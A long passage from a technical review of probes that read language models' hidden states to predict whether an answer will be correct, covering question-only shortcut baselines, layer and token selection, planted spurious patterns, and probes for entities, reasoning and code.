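| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.692 |
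| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 0.731 |
| Explain | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.629 |
| Explain | New subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.623 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a difference of 0.085 for the original Mintaka, which doesn't match its two scores, and elsewhere it gives the AQE for HotpotQA as 0.701.

On the original datasets, predictions from the question alone reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83. On new subjects, the probe's score fell most on ParaRel, where it had been highest, from 0.888 to 0.703. The pattern was the same for Llama 3 70B, with a fall from 0.899 to 0.687. Question-only scores stayed above chance (0.5) even in the versions with fewer shortcuts, so some clues remained that the researchers hadn't found.

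The detector in the last column has much less room for shortcuts. It prompts the model to answer in one word and averages the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Without that instruction, about 85% of the model's explanations started by repeating the name in the question, which a model can do confidently even if it knows nothing about the subject. With the instruction, only 12% did. One-word confidence did much worse than the probe on the original ParaRel but slightly better on new subjects. This resembles Kossen and colleagues' finding that signs of uncertainty transfer better than accuracy probes do. However, the method did poorly on long explanations, where the probe still did better on new subjects.

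### Whether the two parts add up

The subtraction assumes that the two contributions add, but on ParaRel they don't. The model's ordinary confidence, measured without the one-word instruction, got an AUROC of 0.710, which is 0.210 above chance. The question-only score is 0.326 above chance. If the two added, a probe using both would score 0.5 + 0.210 + 0.326 = 1.036, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. The actual probe scored 0.888.

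The two parts overlap because a model that is weak in history will usually also be less confident on history questions. The subject and the model's confidence therefore partly predict the same errors. Subtraction attributes all of this shared information to the question and only 0.062 to the model.

Seo and colleagues describe the AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a way of dividing a result among the factors that produced it. A full Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over both orders, first when it is added on its own and then when it is added to the other. Using confidence as a stand-in for the model side, this gives

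$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.710 - 0.5) + (0.888 - 0.826)\right] \approx 0.136$$

for the model and about 0.252 for the question. The model's share of the above-chance score rises from 16% to 35%. Confidence is an imperfect stand-in, since it fell to 0.595 on new subjects and so probably contains some question-side information itself. But the calculation shows how much the answer depends on the method.

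The difference also doubled on ParaRel, from 0.062 to 0.128, when the test moved to new subjects. The researchers take this to mean that a classifier uses more model-side information when shortcuts are scarce. Another possible explanation is that the original question-only score was so high that the probe had little room to improve on it. The difference can also overstate the model's contribution, because it includes the effect of any clue in the question that sBERT misses. The AQE is good evidence that published scores overstate what probes detect about the model, but it is a poor measure of how much they overstate it.

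Comparing several answers to the same question avoids the subtraction. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) did this for reasoning models. It predicted whether an attempt would succeed from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of published probes, without using the reasoning. When a probe compared attempts at the same problem, on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, it was at chance early in the reasoning and its average AUROC never exceeded 0.556.

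Some within-question tests have come out differently. Orgad and colleagues' probe and Gekhman and colleagues' probe both distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's subject or format can't explain. Both probes used hidden states from the answer itself, so these results don't support probes that run before the answer starts. Some of the signal may also come from the answer's wording. In one of Kirin's analyses, a hidden-state probe scored 0.655 within questions and a classifier based on word and letter counts scored 0.611, a difference that could be due to chance.

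### Questions from after the training cutoff

A model's training data stops at a cutoff date. If a test mixes easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about events after it, the model will get nearly all its right answers on the first kind. A probe trained to predict correctness can then succeed by checking whether the question mentions a recent year.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions to separate the effect of the question from that of the model's knowledge. It includes 153 obscure questions about events before the training cutoff, which the model probably met in training but often gets wrong. For example, when asked who was US president from 1909 to 1913, Qwen3 1.7B answered Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft. The model correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions about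 events before the cutoff, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the questions about events after the cutoff.

The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question. Kazei compared it with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. One used the words in the question, and another used simple features such as its length, any year it mentioned and the number of capitalised words. The other two added the subject and then the category (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff). The table shows the accuracy of the probe and of the best of these baselines:

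| Prediction | Always guessing the commoner label | Best baseline | Probe | Probe's gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beat guessing by 32 points. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared against a classifier that used only the question and its labels, so the 32-point gain is not strong evidence of self-knowledge. The remaining gains in predicting correctness were within the variation between test folds.

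The probe was better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden state just before the first word has to contain it. Most refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe largely detected that the model was about to write them. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent.

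The probe had a much larger advantage on Llama 3.2 3B. On two public trivia datasets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points on that model, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 on Qwen3 1.7B. The advantage on Llama was still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the model's refusals. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the probe's advantage was only 5.8 points on Qwen3 4B, which is larger than the Llama model and which Kazei tested on only one of the datasets. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been getting confidently wrong. If so, the ability to predict errors is partly trained in, as Kadavath and Kapoor and their colleagues would expect.

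So the sceptics' explanation fits some models much better than others. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also found that linear probes beat baselines based on a question's words and length. But Kazei's baselines are hand-made, and a stronger text classifier might close more of the gap. All four models are also very small, with at most about four billion parameters.

### Planting a false pattern

Like the probes above, a language model can learn a shortcut during training, and it can then use that shortcut to give confident wrong answers. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such shortcuts to test whether detectors would still work.

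They invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, so a higher $\rho$ made the shortcut stronger. Otherwise, they picked the attribute at random. They trained small language models on texts about half of these people, then asked for the birthplaces of people from the training texts and of new people made by changing a middle name. A good detector would flag the answers about the new people, since the training texts didn't include their birthplaces.

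Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but nearly all, including linear probes on hidden states, got much worse as it rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as $\rho$ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

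This test may be harsher than it looks. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and a new person came from the same population, guessing the birthplace from the surname would be right more than 90% of the time, so confidence in the guess is reasonable. The detectors failed to tell remembered facts from good guesses, which is not quite the same as failing to tell true answers from false ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why confidence fails here. In their simplified model, each input has a label of +1 or −1. In the region with a strong pattern, 99% of labels follow it, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on one side and −0.98 on the other. A predictor that learns the pattern outputs values close to these throughout the region, even for inputs it never saw in training. A detector that flags predictions whose strength is below a threshold will therefore miss all the wrong ones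 there, unless the threshold is above 0.98. The proof covers confidence thresholds but not probes, so the evidence on probes comes only from the experiments.

They then looked for the same effect in existing models, using SimpleQA. One of its questions asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears alongside "computer scientist" in Wikipedia far more often. They measured how often the names in each question and the model's answer appear together in Wikipedia articles, and sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, and linear probes got worse along with the rest. Overlap is only a rough measure of a false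 association, since the right answer often appears alongside the question's names too.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found similar difficulties with questions about scientists that set a model's reasoning against its prior associations. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes got the combined question wrong even when it could state each of the two necessary facts on its own. On these questions, three hidden-state detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and semantic entropy scored 0.52. A checker that compared the two candidates using the scientists' profiles scored 0.93. Errors in which a model has the facts but misuses them are hard to detect from the model alone, at least with these detectors.

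### Why a shortcut can still be useful

Someone who only wants fewer wrong answers may not care why a probe works. In the science and history example, a system that answers everything gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If it declines every history question, it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the share of its answers that are right rises from 50% to 80%.

Some systems deliberately use the question this way. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) decides when a model should look up documents based on features such as the type of question, how many reasoning steps it needs and how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the names it mentions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the popularity of the names in a question as a simple trigger for looking things up, because models do worse on rarely mentioned facts. None of these signals requires access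 to hidden states, so a probe that has learned only them is an unnecessarily complicated way to get them.

The shortcut causes problems even in practical use. The system that declines all history questions rejects 20 correct answers, including any about Lincoln. It also stops helping when the questions change. If they were all about history, for example, it would answer none of them. And if a new version of the model becomes good at history, the old probe will keep predicting errors until someone retrains it.

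A probe can be useful without showing that the model has self-knowledge. A classifier trained on Llama's results may learn that Llama is bad at history, but it learns this from the labels and could do so without Llama's hidden states. A probe's high score is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it beats the score of a good classifier that sees only the question.

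## Which layers and which answer tokens carry the signal

A model's hidden state at the end of a question is the same whichever answer it goes on to sample. If the question asks for the capital of Connecticut, a probe on that state must give "Hartford" and "New Haven" the same score. The probe can detect that the question is hard or that the model is weak on the subject, but it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. If a probe predicts correctness better after the model has written the answer, it is probably using something about that answer.

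### A map across layers and tokens

Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and for the tokens from the end of the question to the end of the reply. On Mistral-7b-instruct, the probes already scored well right after the question. The score fell as the model began its reply, peaked at the tokens that state the answer, and rose again, but less, at the end. The pattern was similar on nearly all their datasets and models.

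The signal peaks at the exact answer tokens, meaning those where changing them would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". When the answer took several tokens, the last one gave the best results, and the token just after it did about as well.

The table gives AUROCs for two models on trivia, the test of pronouns and gender stereotypes, and maths. The last row is a baseline that needs no training. It uses the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

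| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, pronouns | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, pronouns | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token score in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

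For Mistral, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths. For Llama, it raised the AUROC on trivia only from 0.81 to 0.83, so the benefit depends on the model and the task.

On trivia, the probes reached much of their score before the answer. Mistral's probe at the end of the question scored 0.76, higher than its probe on the last token. Comparing only those two positions would suggest that the answer adds nothing, which may be one reason researchers disagree about where to probe. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of text that mixes Hindi and English, probes both positions at every layer because earlier results conflict. On maths, the exact answer adds far more than on trivia, about 0.20 for both models.

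Part of the gain comes from ignoring irrelevant words. The untrained baseline also improved on Mistral's trivia answers, from 0.63 over the whole reply to 0.75 over the exact answer. But token scores can't explain the peak on the pronoun test, where the baseline scored 0.53 and the probe scored 0.92.

### Finding the answer in a reply

A program can't directly apply Orgad and colleagues' definition, though it is useful for checking by hand. When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, they find the answer with simple rules. For open questions, they search the reply for the reference answer. If it isn't there, they ask Mistral-7b-instruct to copy out the short answer, trying up to five times and checking that the result appears in the reply. They drop questions for which this fails, so that a failed search can't be used as evidence that the answer is wrong.

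This procedure locates most correct answers by matching the reference and most wrong answers by using a language model to mark where they begin and end, a difference that could still give the probe a small clue. A deployed system has no reference answer, so it would need a language model to locate the answer in every open-ended reply. That seems feasible, since the four models extracted the exact answer from their own trivia replies in 95% to 99% of 1,000 cases. But it adds a second generation to a method whose main attraction is that it needs almost no extra computation. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a smaller system to extract the answers.

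Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, propose probing the last token of the first sentence as a substitute that takes less computation. Models often state the answer in that sentence and then ramble. Asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the Ozark Mountains and repeated itself until it reached the 30-token limit. Cutting replies off after the first sentence improved every detector they tested, and helped much more on Llama than on Mistral 7B Instruct, which usually stopped after one sentence.

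Some of Llama's problem came from the test itself, because the limit often made the "last token" a word in the middle of a sentence. The rule also fails when the answer comes late or changes. When asked whether two film directors shared a nationality, Llama began with "No" but concluded that the answer was yes.

### Why middle layers do best, and how to choose one

Orgad and colleagues found that probes usually work best on middle to later layers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) found that the best layers were slightly before the middle on four sets of short questions. The median best layer was 44% or 45% of the way through all three models, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

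A likely reason is that early layers haven't yet combined the question with the answer, while the last layers are preparing the next word. Wang, Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the intrinsic dimension of each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states of different answers vary. To estimate it, they take each hidden state's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. If the states fill $d$ dimensions, the share of ratios above $x$ is

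$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten, because in many dimensions the second neighbour is almost as close as the first.

The intrinsic dimension usually peaked in the middle layers and often reached a second, higher peak near the output. Wang, Cao and colleagues think the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects wording, which returns as the model prepares to choose a token. They therefore select a layer without using labels, by taking the first peak that isn't followed by a steady rise over the next seven layers.

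Across five question-answering datasets, the first-peak rule had the highest average AUROC of seven ways of choosing a layer, with 0.725 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.853 on Mistral 7B Instruct. The choice mattered a lot, as the worst method scored 0.603 on Llama and 0.739 on Mistral. But the ordinary method of training a probe on each layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss was almost as good as the first-peak rule, at 0.725 and 0.846. The rule had a clearer advantage in detecting errors in summaries, where it scored 0.771 on Mistral and the ordinary method scored 0.712. Computing the first-peak rule for all 32 layers took about 10 seconds and training the probes took about 30, so speed is a weak reason to prefer it.

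Choosing the layer on test data inflates the reported score, and the inflation is larger when the test set is smaller. Suppose 28 layers are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.75, and the test set has 150 answers, half of them correct. Each layer's measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 28 would on average be about two standard errors too high, giving a reported AUROC of 0.83. The inflation is smaller in practice because real layers hold similar vectors and are tested on the same questions. With 10,000 test answers, it would be at most about 0.01. Choosing among several token positions on the test data as well increases the inflation.

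Orgad and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer for each token on validation data. Fujikawa and Sato do the same, and they search the same layers for every method to keep the comparison fair. On the 70-billion-parameter model, their search picked layer 76 for one method on trivia but layers 32 to 46 for the rest. They found that scores were nearly flat around the peak in such cases, so the "best layer" in a paper is sometimes only weak evidence of where the signal is.

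For some tasks, no layer helps much. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained probes to mark the wrong tokens in text that Mistral 7B Instruct wrote from supplied documents. Linear probes on four layers had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, and a larger network that reads the sequence in both directions reached 0.64. A detector that used no hidden states scored 0.77 to 0.83. Choosing a better layer or combining all of them didn't raise the probes to that level. Probes that judge whole replies can reach about 0.87, so a hidden state may show that a reply contains an error without showing which token is wrong. The entity probes described earlier were much better at marking tokens, but they looked for errors of fact, not conflicts with a document.

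### Learning which tokens to read

A detector can also learn which hidden states to use through multiple-instance learning, where each training label applies to a whole group of examples and the classifier learns which members matter. Here the group is all the hidden states in a reply, and the label records whether the reply contains an error, so nobody has to mark the exact answer.

HaMI, a detector from 2025, gives every token a score and averages the top 10%. Fujikawa and Sato instead revive a design from older work on classifying sentences. For a reply with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, it computes

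$$u_i = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h_i), \qquad v_j = \max_{i \le T}\,(u_i)_j, \qquad p = \sigma(w^{\top}v)$$

The matrix $W$ turns each hidden state into 256 learned features, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The maximum then keeps each feature's highest value across the reply's tokens, so one feature's value can come from the third token and another's from the fortieth. A linear layer turns these 256 values into a probability of error.

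If a feature has the value 5 at one token of a 20-token reply and 0 at the others, its maximum is 5 but its mean is 0.25, so averaging nearly erases it. Averaging also weakens training for the same reason. Fujikawa and Sato prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if only $s$ of the $T$ tokens are informative, the squared size of the training gradient is larger for the maximum than for the mean by a factor that grows as $(T/s)^2$.

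The comparison of these designs used four sets of short questions, whose scores the table averages, and long factual answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Short, Llama 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, Llama 70B | Long, Llama 8B | Long, Mistral 12B | Long, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
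| HaMI, top-scoring tokens | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

The maximum design was best throughout, and its lead over the last-token probe was larger on long answers. A fuller version of HaMI, which also uses the agreement among five sampled answers, did better on short questions for the smallest model (0.877) and slightly worse for the other two models. It processed less than one answer per second, while the maximum design processed thousands.

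The long-answer results are less certain. GPT-5 mini labelled those answers from its own knowledge, without references, and the training sets for the 12- and 70-billion-parameter models contained only 69 and 35 answers with errors, respectively. Fujikawa and Sato didn't include a probe on exact answer tokens, so their results don't show whether a probe that learns which tokens to use does as well as one applied to the exact answer tokens.

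A detector that reads many positions can also learn to use position as a shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, for models that describe images, a score based only on how far into the caption an object appears did about as well as established detectors that use the model's internal signals. Those detectors' scores were also highly correlated with position.

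### The token just after the answer

Orgad and colleagues' finding that the token after the answer works as well as the answer itself fits with experiments at Google DeepMind by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026). In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, they showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own answer, followed by a newline and then a request to rate its confidence. The newline's hidden state therefore can't depend on the request.

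They changed the hidden states at particular tokens and measured the effect on the rating:

- Adding a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers moved the rating up or down. At the newline, this worked best in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, it worked best in layers 30 to 35, and one token after the newline it had no effect.
- Copying in the newline state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating for a high-confidence one, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence answer didn't shift it in this way.
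- Stopping the newline from drawing on the answer's tokens changed about 20% of the ratings.

The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result at the newline and retrieve it when producing a rating. The stored result seems to reflect more than the answer's probability, since six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the newline state explained 38%.

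The same interventions had no effect at the token just before the answer. Yet probes could still predict correctness from positions where the interventions did nothing. Probe scores therefore show where information can be read, but the model may use it elsewhere or not at all. Levinstein and Herrmann hold that a model must use a pattern for it to count as representing truth, and testing that condition requires this kind of intervention. Here, though, the interventions concern the model's stated confidence, which predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71.

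### Answers inside long reasoning

Reasoning models write long working before they reply, and often reach an answer, then go back and rework it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether each of these intermediate answers is correct. They split the working at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and marked it right or wrong. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the piece. It is a small neural network, though the hyperparameter search often chose a linear probe instead.

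Zhang and colleagues tested probes on six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using three sets of maths problems and one of logic puzzles. The AUROC was above 0.7 in most cases. It was above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, but only 0.67 for an eight-billion-parameter model on the logic puzzles. The probes were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error below 0.1 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and 0.14 at worst. The same kind of probe did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct than on a reasoning model built from the same base. The researchers suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal, which would partly support the view that models have to be trained to have this ability.

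The signal was present before the model had written each answer. On one eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The early signal may come from the reasoning so far, but it may also come from the previous attempt, because a new piece often rechecks an answer already on the page. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* suggests that the difficulty of the problem could also contribute at every position.

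Zhang and colleagues stopped the model once the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. A probe that detected only easy problems would also stop early on problems where that doesn't hurt accuracy, so the saving is useful either way but is weak evidence that the model represents whether its answer is correct.

### Truth or commitment

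If a probe's accuracy peaks at the answer tokens, the probe is not relying only on the question's difficulty, but it could still be detecting the model's confidence in its answer. Models tend to be more confident in right answers, so a probe that detects confidence would also predict correctness.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that on multiple-choice science questions, a probe could identify the option a model would choose from the newline after the last option, before the model began its answer. When they shuffled the option letters, this newline still indicated the chosen option's position, but its letter became readable only later. The labels were the model's own choices, however, so predicting a confidently wrong choice would count as a success. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found confidence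 signals at the last token before a multiple-choice answer, and concluded that models decline to answer based on this confidence and have no separate access to whether they are right.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, trained probes on the token after the answer to predict whether Gemma would say yes or no when asked if its answer was correct. Gemma said yes to 68% of its wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958, while the best combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and correctness reached 0.715. So the hidden state records whether the model will call a wrong answer correct. It also holds a little information about whether the model can fix the answer. Among wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would be right with an AUROC of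 0.614, while the best measure based on the model's outputs was no better than chance.

To tell whether the peak reflects truth or only commitment, researchers need answers for which the two differ. One test is to take questions to which a model gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often, and check whether the probe prefers the right one. Orgad and colleagues did this in part when they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, and the probe's gains were among the largest on questions with two competing answers. This is the best evidence so far that the peak reflects something other than commitment.

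Another test would map the signal across layers and tokens separately for errors that the model repeats every time. If the peak at the answer disappeared for these errors, it would mostly reflect the model's commitment to its answer. Tan and colleagues' accuracy probes scored lower on such errors but stayed well above chance, which suggests that the signal reflects both commitment and correctness. A third test would train two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict correctness and one to predict the model's own verdict, and compare them only where the two labels disagree. The wrong answers that Gemma endorsed would supply many such cases.

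## Predicting success from the question alone

A question-only probe reads the model's hidden state after the last token of the question, before the answer begins, and estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly. If the chance of success is low, the system can decline to answer, look up documents first or send the question to a stronger model.

Such a probe gives every answer to the same question the same score, so even a perfect one ranks answers imperfectly when the model answers some questions correctly only part of the time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 50% of the time on the rest, and the probe outputs exactly 0.9 and 0.5. With 100 answers to each kind of question, 140 answers are right and 60 are wrong, which makes 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 4,500 pairs, ties in 3,400 and scores lower in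 500. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is about 0.74, even though the probe's probabilities are exactly correct.

### P(IK) and hints in the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) head was an early estimator of whether a model would answer correctly, based on the question alone. They describe P(IK) as a question about the model, since its labels record how often that particular model succeeds. Their P(True) method estimates whether a given answer is right, which is a question about the world.

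The head trained only on trivia could rank arithmetic, story-completion and coding problems, though again with poor calibration. Other experiments kept the task the same and changed the prompt. Although the head had trained on bare questions, its estimate rose when the researchers added a relevant source text to a trivia question or a useful hint to a maths problem. It also responded appropriately to wrong and distracting hints, so it doesn't score a question only by its topic or phrasing.

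These experiments can't show that the head detects what its own model knows, because a source text or a good hint makes a question easier for any model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general. They partly tested this by comparing two models with different training data, and found only a small advantage for a model trained on its own results.

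### What a model knows about a name

Many factual questions are about one person, place or work, so how much a model knows about that subject should help predict whether it answers correctly. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe called KEEN that uses only the subject's name. They give the model a text such as "This document describes Napoleon" and take the hidden state at the last token of the name. They rescale each coordinate, then average the state over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then predicts the share of questions about Napoleon that the model will answer correctly.

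KEEN's training and test questions, written for the paper, cover 3,472 entities from a public dataset, with an average of 5.3 questions per entity. Across six models, KEEN's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy on each entity, so they explain 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy. With so few questions per entity, the measured accuracy is noisy, which lowers the correlation any method can reach.

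Fame might explain KEEN's success, because models know more about famous people. Gottesman and Geva measured fame by views of the entity's Wikipedia page, which had a correlation of at most 0.32 with accuracy. This may understate how well fame predicts accuracy. When they used a thresholded logarithm of the views, the correlation with the factual accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B rose to 0.65, about the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN did better than this measure in every other comparison.

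The best evidence that KEEN detects something about the model comes from an experiment in which Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities. KEEN's scores rose for those entities and tended to fall for the others. The entities' names and fame had not changed, so neither can explain the difference. KEEN's scores were also lower for entities on which the model hedged more often.

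KEEN's main limitation is that it gives each name a single score. Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, and KEEN's score doesn't show which ones.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism that may explain how hidden states come to carry this information. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large set. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. Some of the ones they found indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about.

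Ferrando and colleagues also changed these directions while a chat model was running, which changed whether it refused to answer. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the name to the last token of the prompt. Question-only probes usually read the hidden state at that token, so this mechanism may account for part of what they detect.

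The model therefore uses these directions, as Levinstein and Herrmann require of a representation of truth. But Ferrando and colleagues showed this for refusals, and a model that recognises a painter's name, for example, may still get the year of birth wrong.

### A direction trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether one direction in a model's hidden states predicts success on many kinds of question. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions it got right and of those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages:

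$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A question scores high if its hidden state lies towards the average for correctly answered questions. The method has no weights to tune, so it is less likely than a flexible classifier to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

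They calculated the direction from trivia questions and tested it on five other sets of questions, one each on famous people's years of birth, the countries cities are in, the countries that won Olympic events, simple sums, and grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K.

One baseline was a logistic regression on a vector representing the question's text, from a commercial embedding model that had nothing to do with the model being tested. This classifier also trained on the trivia results. The other baseline asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models:

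| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the direction, and a more flexible version based on decision trees averaged 0.86. The trivia result alone is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain anything that isn't in the question's text.

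On questions about birth years, cities, sums and medals, the direction beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one exception, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on simple sums scored 0.913, against 0.835 for the direction. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics cause errors, which helps little when every question has the same form.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal about the model's own competence. But a general signal of how well known something is could transfer in the same way. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which almost any model would know. A baseline using page views, like Gottesman and Geva's, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

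The direction trained on trivia questions was close to chance on the word problems, with an accuracy of 50%. More training data didn't help, although about 2,560 trivia questions were enough to match the full set's performance on the other tasks. A direction trained on the word problems themselves reached 65% to 67%, so there was some signal, but along a different direction.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about quantities may have separate internal checks. The way the models answered may also matter. Their models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, while the models in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* solved 85% to 95% of problems from the same benchmark. The lower-scoring models probably answered without writing out their working, so the result may not carry over to models that do.

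Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest scores, below those the model answered incorrectly. The direction may measure confidence, and a model may decline to answer when its confidence is very low. This would fit Ferrando and colleagues' finding that directions for known and unknown names affect refusals.

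But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they calculated the direction. The direction may therefore partly detect that a model is about to decline, which Kazei found much easier to predict than a wrong answer. Recalculating it without these replies would show how much they affect the result. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals in a second experiment on Gemma 2 models and still found a feature that predicted errors well.

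### Code

Code is a good test for these probes because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed on 40% of them. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks in each split.

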